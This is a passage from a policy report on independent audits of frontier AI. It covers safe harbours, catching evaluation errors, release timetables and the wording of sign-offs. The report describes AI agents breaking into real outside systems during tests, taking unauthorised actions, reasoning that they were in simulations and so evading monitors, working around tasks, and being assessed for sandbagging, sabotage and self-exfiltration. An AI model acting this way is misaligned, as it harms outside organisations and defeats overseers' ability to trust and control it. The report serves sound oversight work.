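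| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | The developer, subject to the Commission's powers | It helps with the regulator but is no defence against victims |

None of these rules gives an auditor a say in release decisions, and none exempts a developer from liability merely because it passed an audit. The White House Accord doesn't mention liability.

### Whether a safe harbour would make AI safer

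Supporters of a safe harbour point out that audits are expensive and can produce damaging evidence, so a developer may avoid a voluntary audit if it gets nothing in return. Under California's final law, audits are optional, and a developer that undergoes one now gains only a piece of evidence that a court can disregard. BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed the late amendments clarifying that developers need not hire a verifier. It argued that impact assessments and risk management programmes can ensure responsible development without the concerns that outside audits raise. Companies that take this view seem unlikely to volunteer for audits in large numbers.

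The opposing argument is that a developer with a certificate has less reason to look for faults that the auditor missed. How serious this problem is depends on how well lawsuits would work without certification.

Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance each year of causing $400 million of harm. If its victims could always recover their losses, its expected liability would be $20 million a year. A $1 million audit that lowered the chance of harm to 3 percent would cut that liability by $8 million, so the developer would buy the audit even without a safe harbour. It would also pay $3 million for further tests that lowered the chance by another percentage point, because they would save it $4 million. If the audit gave it a complete defence against liability, those further tests would save it nothing, and it would have no financial reason to run them.

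But suppose victims could win only one time in ten, because they usually can't prove what went wrong inside the model. The developer's expected liability would be $2 million. The audit would save it $0.8 million, which is less than the audit costs, and the further tests would save $0.4 million. Without a safe harbour, the developer would pay for neither. A complete defence would be worth $2 million to the developer, so it would buy the audit. The safe harbour wouldn't discourage further testing, because the developer wouldn't have done any without it.

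A safe harbour therefore does the most good where the law is too weak to make developers careful, and the most harm where the law already makes them careful. AI has features of both situations. Victims may struggle to prove that a particular model caused their loss, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the developer could pay. But the leading developers are rich and well known, which makes them attractive to sue.

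Even in the second example, the developer would buy the audit for the defence, not to find faults. An auditor that found nothing would provide the same protection and might be cheaper and easier to work with. A complete defence would give developers more reason to shop for a lenient auditor, and hidden-fault tests suggest that even honest auditors miss many concealed faults. If an audited model caused $400 million of harm, the victims would bear the loss.

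American law sometimes gives a manufacturer such protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient could not bring state-law claims over a heart catheter that had burst, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before it went on sale. But the FDA is a public agency that had the power to refuse approval, and it had reviewed whether the device was safe and effective. A private firm's check of part of a system over a few weeks is a much weaker reason to take away a victim's right to sue.

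A narrower safe harbour would avoid some of these problems. It could cover only faults within the audit's stated scope and exclude any that the developer knew about, should have found itself or hid from the auditor. It could also protect the developer only from punitive damages, which courts award to punish misconduct, so that victims could still recover their actual losses. But narrower protection would give developers that did not already want an audit less reason to get one.

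Insurance might achieve more, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has its own reasons to reject a lenient audit and to ask what the auditor left out. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that independent verification would help a market develop for insurance against frontier AI risk, because insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks. (Freedman runs Fathom.) But developers need this insurance only if they remain liable, so a broad safe harbour would remove much of the demand.

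Where the law requires audits, as in Illinois, legislators do not need to offer developers protection from lawsuits to persuade them to be audited. They can leave liability unchanged, which gives developers a reason to want a thorough auditor, since they will have to pay for any fault the auditor misses.

### Holding Anthropic to its word

When Anthropic announced that Accenture's evaluators would work inside the company, it wrote that independent embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability, but help to make it more verifiable". This is the right position for a developer to take, but the statement doesn't specify what Anthropic would owe, or to whom, if its evaluators missed something.

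A regulator might punish Anthropic for deceiving the public if the statement proved false, but "accountability" is too vague to make that easy. A company can remain accountable in the sense that it explains itself after an accident, while its contracts limit what it pays its customers. The most obvious way to make the statement binding is through those contracts, in which Anthropic could promise business customers that no outside evaluation reduces its duties to them or what it would owe them for a breach. That promise would not help people who are hurt by a model but have no contract with the company.

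It would help strangers if the company could not use an evaluation selectively in court. Anthropic could promise that if it ever cites an evaluator's work as proof of its own care, it will give the other side the full report, including the redacted parts and the limits on access, under a confidentiality order if necessary. American courts already apply a similar principle to legal advice. A company that defends itself by saying its lawyers approved its conduct can generally no longer keep that advice secret.

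Company finance also has a way to keep responsibility with the people in charge. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company to certify its financial reports personally, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false one can go to prison. The outside auditor's opinion doesn't excuse them from signing. An AI company could name the executive who decides to release each major model and have that person sign a statement of the evidence, including any important questions the evaluators could not examine. Anthropic could do this voluntarily, but only a law could attach criminal penalties to the signature.

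## Procedures that catch an auditor's mistakes before release

An executive who signs off on a release relies on evidence that may contain mistakes. Auditors and the people who build their tests have found most of their known mistakes only after they had published their results and someone had used them.

### Mistakes in tests and analysis

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's results on about 230 tasks and finding the task length at which the curve crosses a 50 percent success rate. In March, METR (2026) explained that a penalty in its software had made the curves slightly too flat, which moved the crossing point towards longer tasks for the strongest models. Correcting the mistake on 3 March cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. The test runs were fine, and nobody could have spotted the problem from the published number alone.

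In other cases the test itself was faulty. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names the security firm Irregular as the partner whose test environments left Claude models connected to the internet. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither knew the connection was open. In one test, the made-up target company had the same name as a real website. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, and found three cases within a day. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January.

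UK AISI made a different mistake when it deliberately gave agents internet access without telling them what they were allowed to do with it. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considers this a possible cause of two unauthorised actions by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Published test sets contain errors too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems, and a model solves one if its code passes the attached tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* covers OpenAI's examination of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16 percent of the whole set. Because OpenAI examined problems that models often failed, it was more likely to find tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4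 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions.

According to OpenAI, CAISI, a US government institute, found weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and at first judged them harmless, but concluded otherwise after more analysis.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, catalogued mistakes in their own work. They edited the questions in five safety benchmarks to see whether the scores of two small models changed when they should and stayed put when they should not. They ran into five kinds of failure:

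- **Edits that never arrived.** The scoring program built its own copy of each question, so on two benchmarks it never saw one kind of edit. The models would have looked perfectly stable.
- **Unreadable answers.** A program that picked answers out of the models' text could read only 44 percent of them on one benchmark, and it counted the rest as wrong.
- **Scoring the wrong thing.** One model scored 99 percent on a test of stereotyping, which looked like excellent fairness. The program had taken the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer.
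- **Wrong margins of error.** A calculation treated the original and edited versions of the same question as unrelated.
- **A number with two meanings.** One model's answers didn't change at all when the people described in a question changed. Either the model was fair or the test was broken, and the score could not show which.

Li and colleagues introduced a new bug while fixing the first of these. The scoring program looked for two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next words, usually found neither, and used a default instead. The results looked publishable, and the researchers noticed the bug only when they inspected the raw probabilities. Their study is too small to show how common such mistakes are, but it shows that a correction needs checking as much as the original work.

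### Trying out the test before the run

An auditor can catch many broken tests by trying them out first. They can try to reach the internet from the test machine, and check that a correct solution to each task passes and a wrong one fails. The auditor has to look at the exact text that reaches the scoring program to catch edits that never get there.

Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards to verify the network settings before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Partners should also have the model search for ways out of the test environment, under close human supervision. They should confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for a way around it. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"). The prompts in the Irregular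 tests had instead made a false claim about the environment.

The evidence for these checks comes mostly from hindsight. Anthropic thinks careful validation of the connections would have helped reveal the problem sooner. When it reviewed its recent evaluations, it found several more misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside. During an earlier overhaul of its training environments, which are similar software, it flagged more than 10 percent for problems such as broken tasks. At that rate, an auditor who skips the check should expect to run some faulty tests.

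The check might take a few hours for a simple test and several days for a large set of tasks. Very hard tasks take longer because someone has to solve them first. For comparison, Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models for up to five and a half weeks after it discovered the incidents.

### Planted faults and raw transcripts

During the audit, someone outside the team can mix a few fake transcripts of misbehaviour in with the real ones. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the pictures they see. If the auditors find nine planted transcripts out of ten, their methods probably work for that kind of fault. If they find three, they should find out why before concluding anything about the model. Ten transcripts are too few to measure a detection rate precisely, but they are enough to reveal a broken tool. A team that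 normally finds 90 percent would find three or fewer only about once in 100,000 audits.

Writing convincing fakes might take a few days, and whoever plants them has to keep a sealed list of them so that none is reported as a real finding. Planting a fault in a copy of the model is a harder test because the auditor has to get the model to misbehave, but training the copy takes longer. Hidden-fault tests have exposed weaknesses in auditors' methods. However, these tests have been research exercises or a developer's tests of its own audit, so there is little evidence yet on how planting works in an ordinary client audit.

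Auditors should also read some raw transcripts themselves. A person caught two saboteurs this way after an automated agent's summary had obscured them, and Li and colleagues caught their repair bug in a similar way. Reading a random sample works well for catching mistakes that affect many results. If a program misreads 56 percent of answers, someone who reads five at random has a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one error.

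A random sample of transcripts will probably miss rare events. Claude broke into real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, so a random sample of 300 would have had about a 1.3 percent chance of including one. Reading 300 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, and the runs in these incidents would need far more than ten minutes each, since Anthropic estimates that they involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work apiece. An auditor should therefore add to the random sample any transcripts with suspicious results, such as a perfect score, a change of exactly zero, or a run that took ten times as long as the others.

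### Re-analysis from the raw data

A second team could have found the mistake that flattened METR's curves by writing its own code to analyze the raw results. Rerunning METR's code would only have reproduced the mistake, and reading transcripts would not have revealed it because it was made after the transcripts were produced.

Two teams that fit the same curve to the same results should get almost the same number, so even a small difference needs an explanation. A difference of 20 percent needs one even though METR's margins of error often extend to half or double the estimate, because those margins mainly reflect which tasks METR happened to include.

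Re-analysis can also show how much a conclusion depends on reasonable choices. In METR's March post, an analyst took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This could only improve the model's record, yet its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve. Leaving out publicly available tasks, which a model might have seen in training, lowered the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. Most of the alternatives gave lower estimates than METR's standard method, but within its margins of error.

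The main drawback of sharing audit material with another team is the security risk. METR (2026) sorts its information into four categories and puts the output of private models, along with any hidden reasoning, in the second most sensitive. A second organisation would have to protect this material, and the developer would probably have to agree to share it.

Raw results are also of limited use without the settings that produced them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports 120 checks of cybersecurity benchmarks, covering 15 kinds of failure. The researchers could tell whether a failure was present more often than they could measure its effect, because they sometimes could not reconstruct the original settings or would have needed new runs. If others are to check an audit, the auditor has to save the settings on the day of the test.

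### Two auditors who each find 70 percent

Suppose a system has 100 faults and two auditors each find 70. If their misses are independent, the second auditor finds 70 percent of the 30 faults the first one missed, leaving 9 that neither finds.

Suppose 20 of the faults are invisible to both auditors, perhaps because both use the same tests. To find 70 faults, each auditor must find 70 of the 80 visible ones, or 87.5 percent. Each misses 12.5 percent of the visible faults, and both miss 0.125 × 0.125 × 80 = 1.25 of them. Adding the 20 invisible faults gives a total of about 21 that both miss. This is more than twice as many as before, although each auditor's detection rate is the same.

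A third auditor with the same blind spots would reduce the number of missed faults only to about 20. A less skilled second auditor who finds just half of all faults, but misses them independently of the first, would reduce it to 15 (0.5 × 30). It is therefore better to hire a second team that works differently from the first than one that is equally good but works the same way.

Shared blind spots can make two auditors far too confident. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many turn up in a second catch. Auditors can estimate the total number of faults in a similar way, by multiplying the numbers that each found and dividing by the number that both found. If a system has 100 faults and each auditor finds 70, missing faults independently, they will have about 49 in common, and the estimate will be correct: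 70 × 70 / 49 = 100. If there are 20 faults that neither can detect, and they miss the others independently, they will have about 61 in common and estimate a total of 80. Together they will have found about 79, so they will believe that only one fault is left when there are 21.

Anthropic and Irregular had experienced staff, but both assumed that the same connection was closed. A second team that had started with the network logs might have noticed that it was open.

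Re-examining the same evidence with a different method can change the conclusion. In July, Anthropic concluded that the Irregular break-ins were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, mainly because the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later re-ran models from various points in the transcripts, changed the evidence the models saw and examined their internal activity. They concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards believing it was in a simulation, and Anthropic withdrew its earlier claim. The July account had also described an unreleased model that stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. When the researchers re-ran that model, it carried on in most cases, so its original restraint may have been luck.

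When OpenAI (2026) investigated the Hugging Face attack, CrowdStrike helped validate what the models had done on the two companies' networks, while METR and Redwood studied the models' behaviour. These teams mostly answered different questions, so OpenAI got wider coverage, but the teams only partly checked each other's work. A second team can catch an auditor's mistakes only if it uses its own method on at least some of the same questions.

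Two teams cost more than one and raise more false alarms. If each team wrongly flags 5 percent of sound models and their errors are independent, almost 10 percent of sound models will receive a false flag from at least one team. When teams with different methods disagree, they first have to work out whether one has made a mistake or they have measured different things.

### Reviewing the draft

American auditors of listed companies must have each audit reviewed by a senior person who isn't on the audit team. Under the PCAOB's standard AS 1220, this reviewer examines the team's most important judgements and the evidence for them, and the firm can't issue its opinion until the reviewer agrees. Someone who led the same client's audit in either of the previous two years generally can't be the reviewer. Desai wants AI assessors to undergo independent quality review as well.

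Such a reviewer is most likely to catch a conclusion that goes further than the evidence, such as Anthropic's claim about what its models believed. A reviewer might have asked whether anything supported that claim besides the models' own statements. Anthropic explains that it was trying to disclose the incidents quickly, and an auditor with a launch approaching is under similar time pressure.

The review might take an experienced person a few days, and few people are qualified to do it. The evidence from accounting is mixed. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in audits that had also needed this reviewer's agreement, but nobody knows how many other mistakes the reviewers had caught. The reviewer also needs to see material that the public won't. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave METR drafts of its report both with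 and without redactions.

The developer should then have a fixed period to correct factual errors, and the auditor should log every change. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is a useful example. METR began the review on 6 March 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and sent two final versions on 27 April. The original version covers Anthropic's report as it stood, and the updated version covers it with the changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

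One of METR's objections concerned a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had written that none of them believed Claude Opus 4.6 met a threshold for automating research, but one had never directly answered the question. METR dropped the objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to fix the sentence. An appendix explains this, so readers won't think METR had been wrong. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication but did not. METR hopes that in future developers will be able to redact text but not block publication.

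A round of corrections can make a report less accurate overall. Suppose a draft contains ten mistakes, five that make the developer look worse than it is and five that make it look better. The developer points out only the first five, perhaps in good faith, because those are the ones its staff notice. The remaining mistakes all favour the developer. Anthropic's survey had a similar weakness. Five employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic asked them to clarify what they had meant. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but warned that following up selectively can make the risk look lower. While the developer checks a draft, the second team should therefore look for mistakes that make the developer look better than it is.

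Some disagreements will remain after these procedures. If one member of a team of six thinks a test was invalid, the report should include that view, the reasons for it and what evidence would settle the matter. The PCAOB already requires financial auditors to document disagreements about significant conclusions in their working papers, which normally stay private. METR publishes its disagreements with the developer in its reviews. For each main claim, it rates the information and reasoning separately from whether it agrees with the claim, so it could agree that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low while finding significant problems in Anthropic's argument.

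Recording a dissent takes an hour or two, but an audit firm may worry that someone will quote it in court. There is little direct evidence that recording dissents prevents mistakes. The best argument for the practice is that the only person to notice a problem may be the one who read a particular transcript, and a report that gives only the majority's view would leave that problem out.

### Random re-checks after the report

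Another team can repeat part of an audit after the auditor has published. The repeat comes too late to correct the first decision, but an auditor who expects it may work more carefully. In Gujarat, repeated measurements were part of a reform that made auditors more truthful.

How much care re-checking encourages depends on the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. Suppose an overseer re-checks one audit in ten and the second team finds 70 percent of what a careless auditor missed. The auditor then has a 7 percent chance of being caught. If carelessness saves $1 million, the expected penalty exceeds the saving only if being caught costs the auditor more than about $14 million. No small nonprofit could pay that, so the overseer would have to re-check more often or threaten the auditor's accreditation.

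The overseer should choose which audits to repeat at random, and only after the auditors have finished, because otherwise they could save their best work for those audits. The developer must also keep the audited model available, along with its settings and logs. The model OpenAI deactivated after the Hugging Face attack, for example, would not be available for a repeat audit. A securely stored copy that only auditors can run would be enough, and would limit the risks of keeping a dangerous model.

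### AI agents as audit assistants

AI agents can read far more than people can. After missing the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Even at one minute each, a person would need more than 70 years of full-time work to read those.

The new search found all four known incidents again. This was a sensible check, but a search that misses a third of such incidents would still find all four about one time in five. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search. It could learn more by planting a few dozen new and varied examples.

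Reading a random sample of the transcripts the AI has cleared is a good way to find common mistakes, but not rare ones. If a sample of 300 contains no faults, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the cleared transcripts have one. In a search of 481 million transcripts, 1 percent would be almost 5 million.

A transcript can also mislead an AI that reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the attack by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic's researchers gave other copies of Mythos 5 only the individual tool results from the transcript, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. An auditor could therefore have one AI agent read the full transcript and another read only the actions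 and their results, then have a person examine every case where the two disagree.

Human reviewers can also wrongly reject an AI's findings. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use longer than they should have been. An auditor should log each dismissal with a reason and have a second person check some of them. An AI agent should also cite the exact lines that support each claim, so that a person can check it in a minute or two. These citations help reviewers catch false accusations and invented details, but not evidence that the agent left out. The agent should preferably come from a different developer than the model being audited, for the same reason that a second team should use a different method.

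### A release timetable

The hypothetical coding agent from the start of this report could go through these checks before a release on 7 April. As in the earlier example, the auditor tests the 3 March version.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| By 2 March | The auditor tries out the test environment and every task on an older model. Someone outside the team prepares planted transcripts. |
| 3–14 March | The auditor runs the tests and reads raw transcripts every day. A second team examines the same version with a different method. |
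| 15–21 March | The teams exchange raw data, and each re-analyses the other's main result. |
| 22–25 March | A senior reviewer from outside both teams examines the draft. |
| 26–31 March | The developer corrects facts and the auditor logs the changes. The second team looks for mistakes in the developer's favour. Anyone who disagrees writes a dissent. |
| 1 April | Both teams state whether an unresolved disagreement could change a conclusion. |
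| 7 April | Planned release. |
| Later | An overseer may choose the audit for a re-check. |

The filter had met its criterion of blocking 98 percent of attacks, with four successes in 300. Suppose the second team finds three more transcripts in which the attack code almost works and argues that any competent criminal could repair it. If those three count as successes, the filter blocked only 97.7 percent and failed. If the teams still disagree on 1 April, the release should wait.

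The contract should define what counts as a reason to delay the release. A sensible rule would cover any disagreement that could change whether the system meets a stated criterion, and either team could invoke it. The teams would then have up to 14 days to run a test both accept as decisive. In this case, a specialist who had not seen the argument could try to repair the three pieces of code in a sealed laboratory. If the teams still disagreed after 14 days, the auditor would publish both views, and the executive responsible for the release would decide whether to release the system and explain why in writing.

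The auditor can therefore delay a release for a limited time but cannot veto it. A board committee should enforce the delay, because the team that built the product has too strong an interest in meeting the launch date. For a risk of mass casualties, a 14-day limit is probably too short, and a regulator could reasonably require the developer to wait until the question is settled.

### Whether this is too slow

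The timetable adds about two and a half weeks between the last test and the decision. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so these checks would take up about a sixth of the interval. A developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Gomez and colleagues also find that conclusions about a model's behaviour go out of date faster than those about a company's systems or governance, so the delay can make the audit less useful.

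Real reviews can take much longer. METR's review of Anthropic's research-automation argument took nine weeks from its official start to publication, and the model was already public. Few developers would hold back a finished model that long unless a law required it.

Auditors can do much of their work before the model is finished. Between releases, they can examine security, monitoring and decision-making, and try out their tests on older models. They can also start on early versions of the new model. In 2025, UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week from May until August while UK AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards for two products. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI made repairs between rounds. But a tester who works this closely with a developer comes to share the developer's view of the system, so someone who has not taken part should examine the final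 version.

The delay rule would hold up sound models very little if the teams rarely raise false alarms. If at least one team wrongly flags a sound model in 10 percent of cases, and the release then waits the full 14 days, the average delay for a sound model is 1.4 days. But in UK AISI's sandbagging game, the auditors' first attempt flagged every honest model. Under this rule, a test like that would delay every release, and developers would soon ignore it. The rule should therefore apply only to tests that the auditors have already tried on sound models.

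A developer with only a week should keep the check of the test environment and the reading of raw transcripts, which take days and catch mistakes that can invalidate everything else. It should also keep the second team but restrict it to the one or two conclusions that matter most for the release. The full re-analysis can wait until after launch if the developer can withdraw the model when the numbers are wrong. A developer can't withdraw a model whose files anyone can download, so such a release should wait for all the checks.

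The developer needs a shorter version of this timetable before its staff start using an unreleased model that could do serious harm inside the company.

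## How to word a sign-off so that it permits no more than was checked

The full report on the coding agent might run to 60 pages, but most people will see only one sentence from it, on the developer's website. If that sentence is "independently audited and found safe", a customer can't tell which version the auditor examined, what the auditor looked for or whether the result still holds. The auditor can prevent many misunderstandings by stating the audit's limits in the sign-off itself.

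| What the auditor writes | Misuse it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Exact system and version | The developer applies the result to a later model |
| Uses and users covered | A hospital relies on a test of a public chat product |
| Risks tested | Readers take a result about hacking for a result about safety in general |
| Evidence seen, and evidence the developer refused | Readers assume the auditor saw everything |
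| Claims taken on trust | The developer's own statements reach the public as the auditor's findings |
| Assurance level | Readers give a six-week check the weight of a much deeper one |
| Estimated detection rate, or that it is unknown | Readers take "we found nothing" for "there is nothing" |
| What the auditor did not examine | Silence looks like a clean result |
| Validity conditions and expiry date | The developer cites the result after the system has changed |
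| Who may rely on it, and for what | An insurer prices a policy on a report written for the board |
| That it is not a release approval | The developer presents the audit as permission |

A sign-off should name the exact model that was checked, because one product name can cover several. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 drew conclusions about only one model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists six GPT-5 models, and ChatGPT used a router to choose between several of them for each question. Lucas Sato, who answered readers' questions about the evaluation online, agreed that it would be good to specify which model the conclusions covered. In OpenAI's own simulated network attacks, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did much better than gpt-5-thinking, and with hints it became the first model to solve one of the scenarios. OpenAI didn't consider this a significant cyber risk,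 but the larger model's result would have been a poor guide to the smaller model's abilities.

The auditor should list any evidence the developer refused to share beside the conclusion it affects. "The developer declined to show us its training records, so we can't rule out that it trained the model on our tests" is more useful than a general note about limited access. Most auditors will also have to admit they don't know their detection rate, but they can still report how many of the planted transcripts they found.

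A validity condition ends the sign-off when something specific changes, such as the filter's settings. An expiry date covers changes the developer may not notice, such as a trick criminals have learned since March.

The conditions for a sign-off to remain valid need to be easy to check. A condition of "no material change to the system" lets the developer decide what is material. A better condition is that the developer has not added a tool, trained the model further or changed the filter's settings, because anyone with access to the records can check it. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. They suggest automated monitoring for whatever changes quickly, a new review after a major release or serious incident, and periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance.

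But very strict conditions could make a sign-off useless within days. OpenAI trained GPT-5's router continuously, so a sign-off on ChatGPT that lapsed after any further training would have ended almost at once. For small changes, the auditor can instead make the sign-off depend on a repeated test. Suppose the developer makes 300 automated attempts each week, and the sign-off ends if more than six (2 percent) get through. A product that still lets through four in 300 on average would fail by chance about one week in nine. With 3,000 attempts and a limit of 60, this would happen about once in a thousand weeks. The test will stop measuring anything useful if the developer trains the product on these attempts.

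### METR's checklist for GPT-5

METR's GPT-5 evaluation is a good precedent for separating what an auditor checked from what it took on trust. Over three weeks, METR considered whether gpt-5-thinking could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, seriously mislead them about its abilities or sabotage their work, or keep itself running outside human control. METR tentatively concluded that each of these was unlikely.

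METR's tests could not establish this on their own. An automated monitor read 789 of the model's runs and found no clear evidence that the model was hiding its abilities. But people who read some of its reasoning found that it sometimes recognised a test, and once correctly named the exact task. METR acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could have deliberately undermined the evaluation, though it thought this was probably well beyond current models.

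METR therefore asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to the system card's summary, OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results and no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

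METR therefore concluded only that the risks were unlikely if OpenAI's answers were true. If OpenAI later discovered that it had rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning, anyone who had read the conditions would know to reconsider METR's conclusion. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR says the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading.

METR redacted the checklist's specific language from its report, so the public got only a summary of the conditions. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. But a reader who can't see the exact wording may be unable to tell whether a later event breaks a condition.

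OpenAI's answers could also have been honest and still wrong. Anthropic didn't know for months that its models had broken into outside systems, and during that time it could have truthfully said it knew of no such incident. An auditor should therefore ask what the developer searched before answering "none known", and include the reply in the sign-off.

METR also said it expected its conclusion to hold for some further development, for example an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to gpt-5-thinking. That improvement raised the time horizon from about 1 hour 30 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes. METR wanted this margin because its access had come too late to prevent harm inside OpenAI.

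In November 2025, METR checked whether a new model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, fell within that margin. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and found no change critical to these risks in the model's design, training incentives or opportunities. METR again published a summary of OpenAI's assurances, warning that it assumed they were true and had not independently verified them. OpenAI now also said that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work inside the company, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

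METR's November evaluation left out general sabotage of the developer by its own model, which METR had assessed for GPT-5, because it had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to include. METR's list of exclusions let readers see that the newer evaluation didn't cover everything in the older one.

METR also limited its forecast to six months, so in effect it expired in May. METR calculated that, if past trends held, OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which it considered too low to pose the dangers it was assessing. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. For Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate only to 3 hours 50 minutes. A reader who still relied on the November forecast in June would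 have missed a large change in how well METR could measure these models.

### Extending a conclusion to future models

In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It also applied this assessment to future models within a stated scope. This may spare the developer a full new assessment after every small update. But if the developer alone decides which models fall within the scope, it can extend the auditor's agreement to a model the auditor has never seen.

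In its October 2025 review, METR agreed that the risk from both models was low and believed it would also be low for other models within the scope. It found the evidence clear and reasonably complete. It judged the redactions in the public version justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked them accurately.

METR disagreed with part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that Anthropic hadn't specified which tasks it meant, and that the claim did not cover simple reasoning, such as noticing a test or having a misaligned goal. METR therefore thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how rarely the model would misbehave and how reliably monitoring would catch it. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would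 not have made obvious.

This only slightly reduced METR's confidence, because it considered such reasoning unlikely given its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. Those reasons might not apply to a much more capable future model, even one that did the same job as Opus 4. An auditor who accepts a claim about future models should therefore state how capable those models can be and who decides whether a new model is within that limit.

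METR asked Anthropic for assurances similar to OpenAI's and followed up in writing and in interviews. One follow-up helped Anthropic notice an internal miscommunication about how its training methods might make the models' reasoning harder to monitor. This is a good reason to question a developer's statements even when nobody suspects it of lying.

### What reporting standards ask for

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for the background an audit report should give. An audit card states who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also lists "obsolescence criteria", the changes after which a reader should stop relying on the result, such as substantial further training, a new system component or use in a new setting.

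Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025 against this form, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for full information. The average was 0.86. No report explicitly gave obsolescence criteria. Seven included some information about the auditors' access and resources, but none earned full marks for it. Only three, all developers' own papers, disclosed anything about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and they mostly described the people hired to provide a human comparison. The scores measure only what a report disclosed, so a poor audit could score well if its report was thorough.

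Governments and companies have rarely asked for reporting on auditors' access and resources. Of the 21 laws, policies and other frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two called for it.

METR's more recent reports do better. The Codex-Max report lists unverified claims, risks METR had not assessed and a time limit, and the Sol report describes the access OpenAI had provided. Both disclose that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve publication.

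That approval would not satisfy AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter that more than 100 researchers signed in September. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods, findings, access and broader terms. They would allow a developer to redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security or customers' private information. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board and to publish how their conclusions differ from those of employees. OpenAI's summer agreement with METR and Redwood, which stopped the evaluators from independently disclosing redactions, would fail these conditions too. The letter came after both METR reports and the summer agreement, so its conditions can guide future practice but can't show that anyone broke a rule.

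The letter refers to AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the forum published on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR's report on four companies in February and March 2026 was one of the first to use it.

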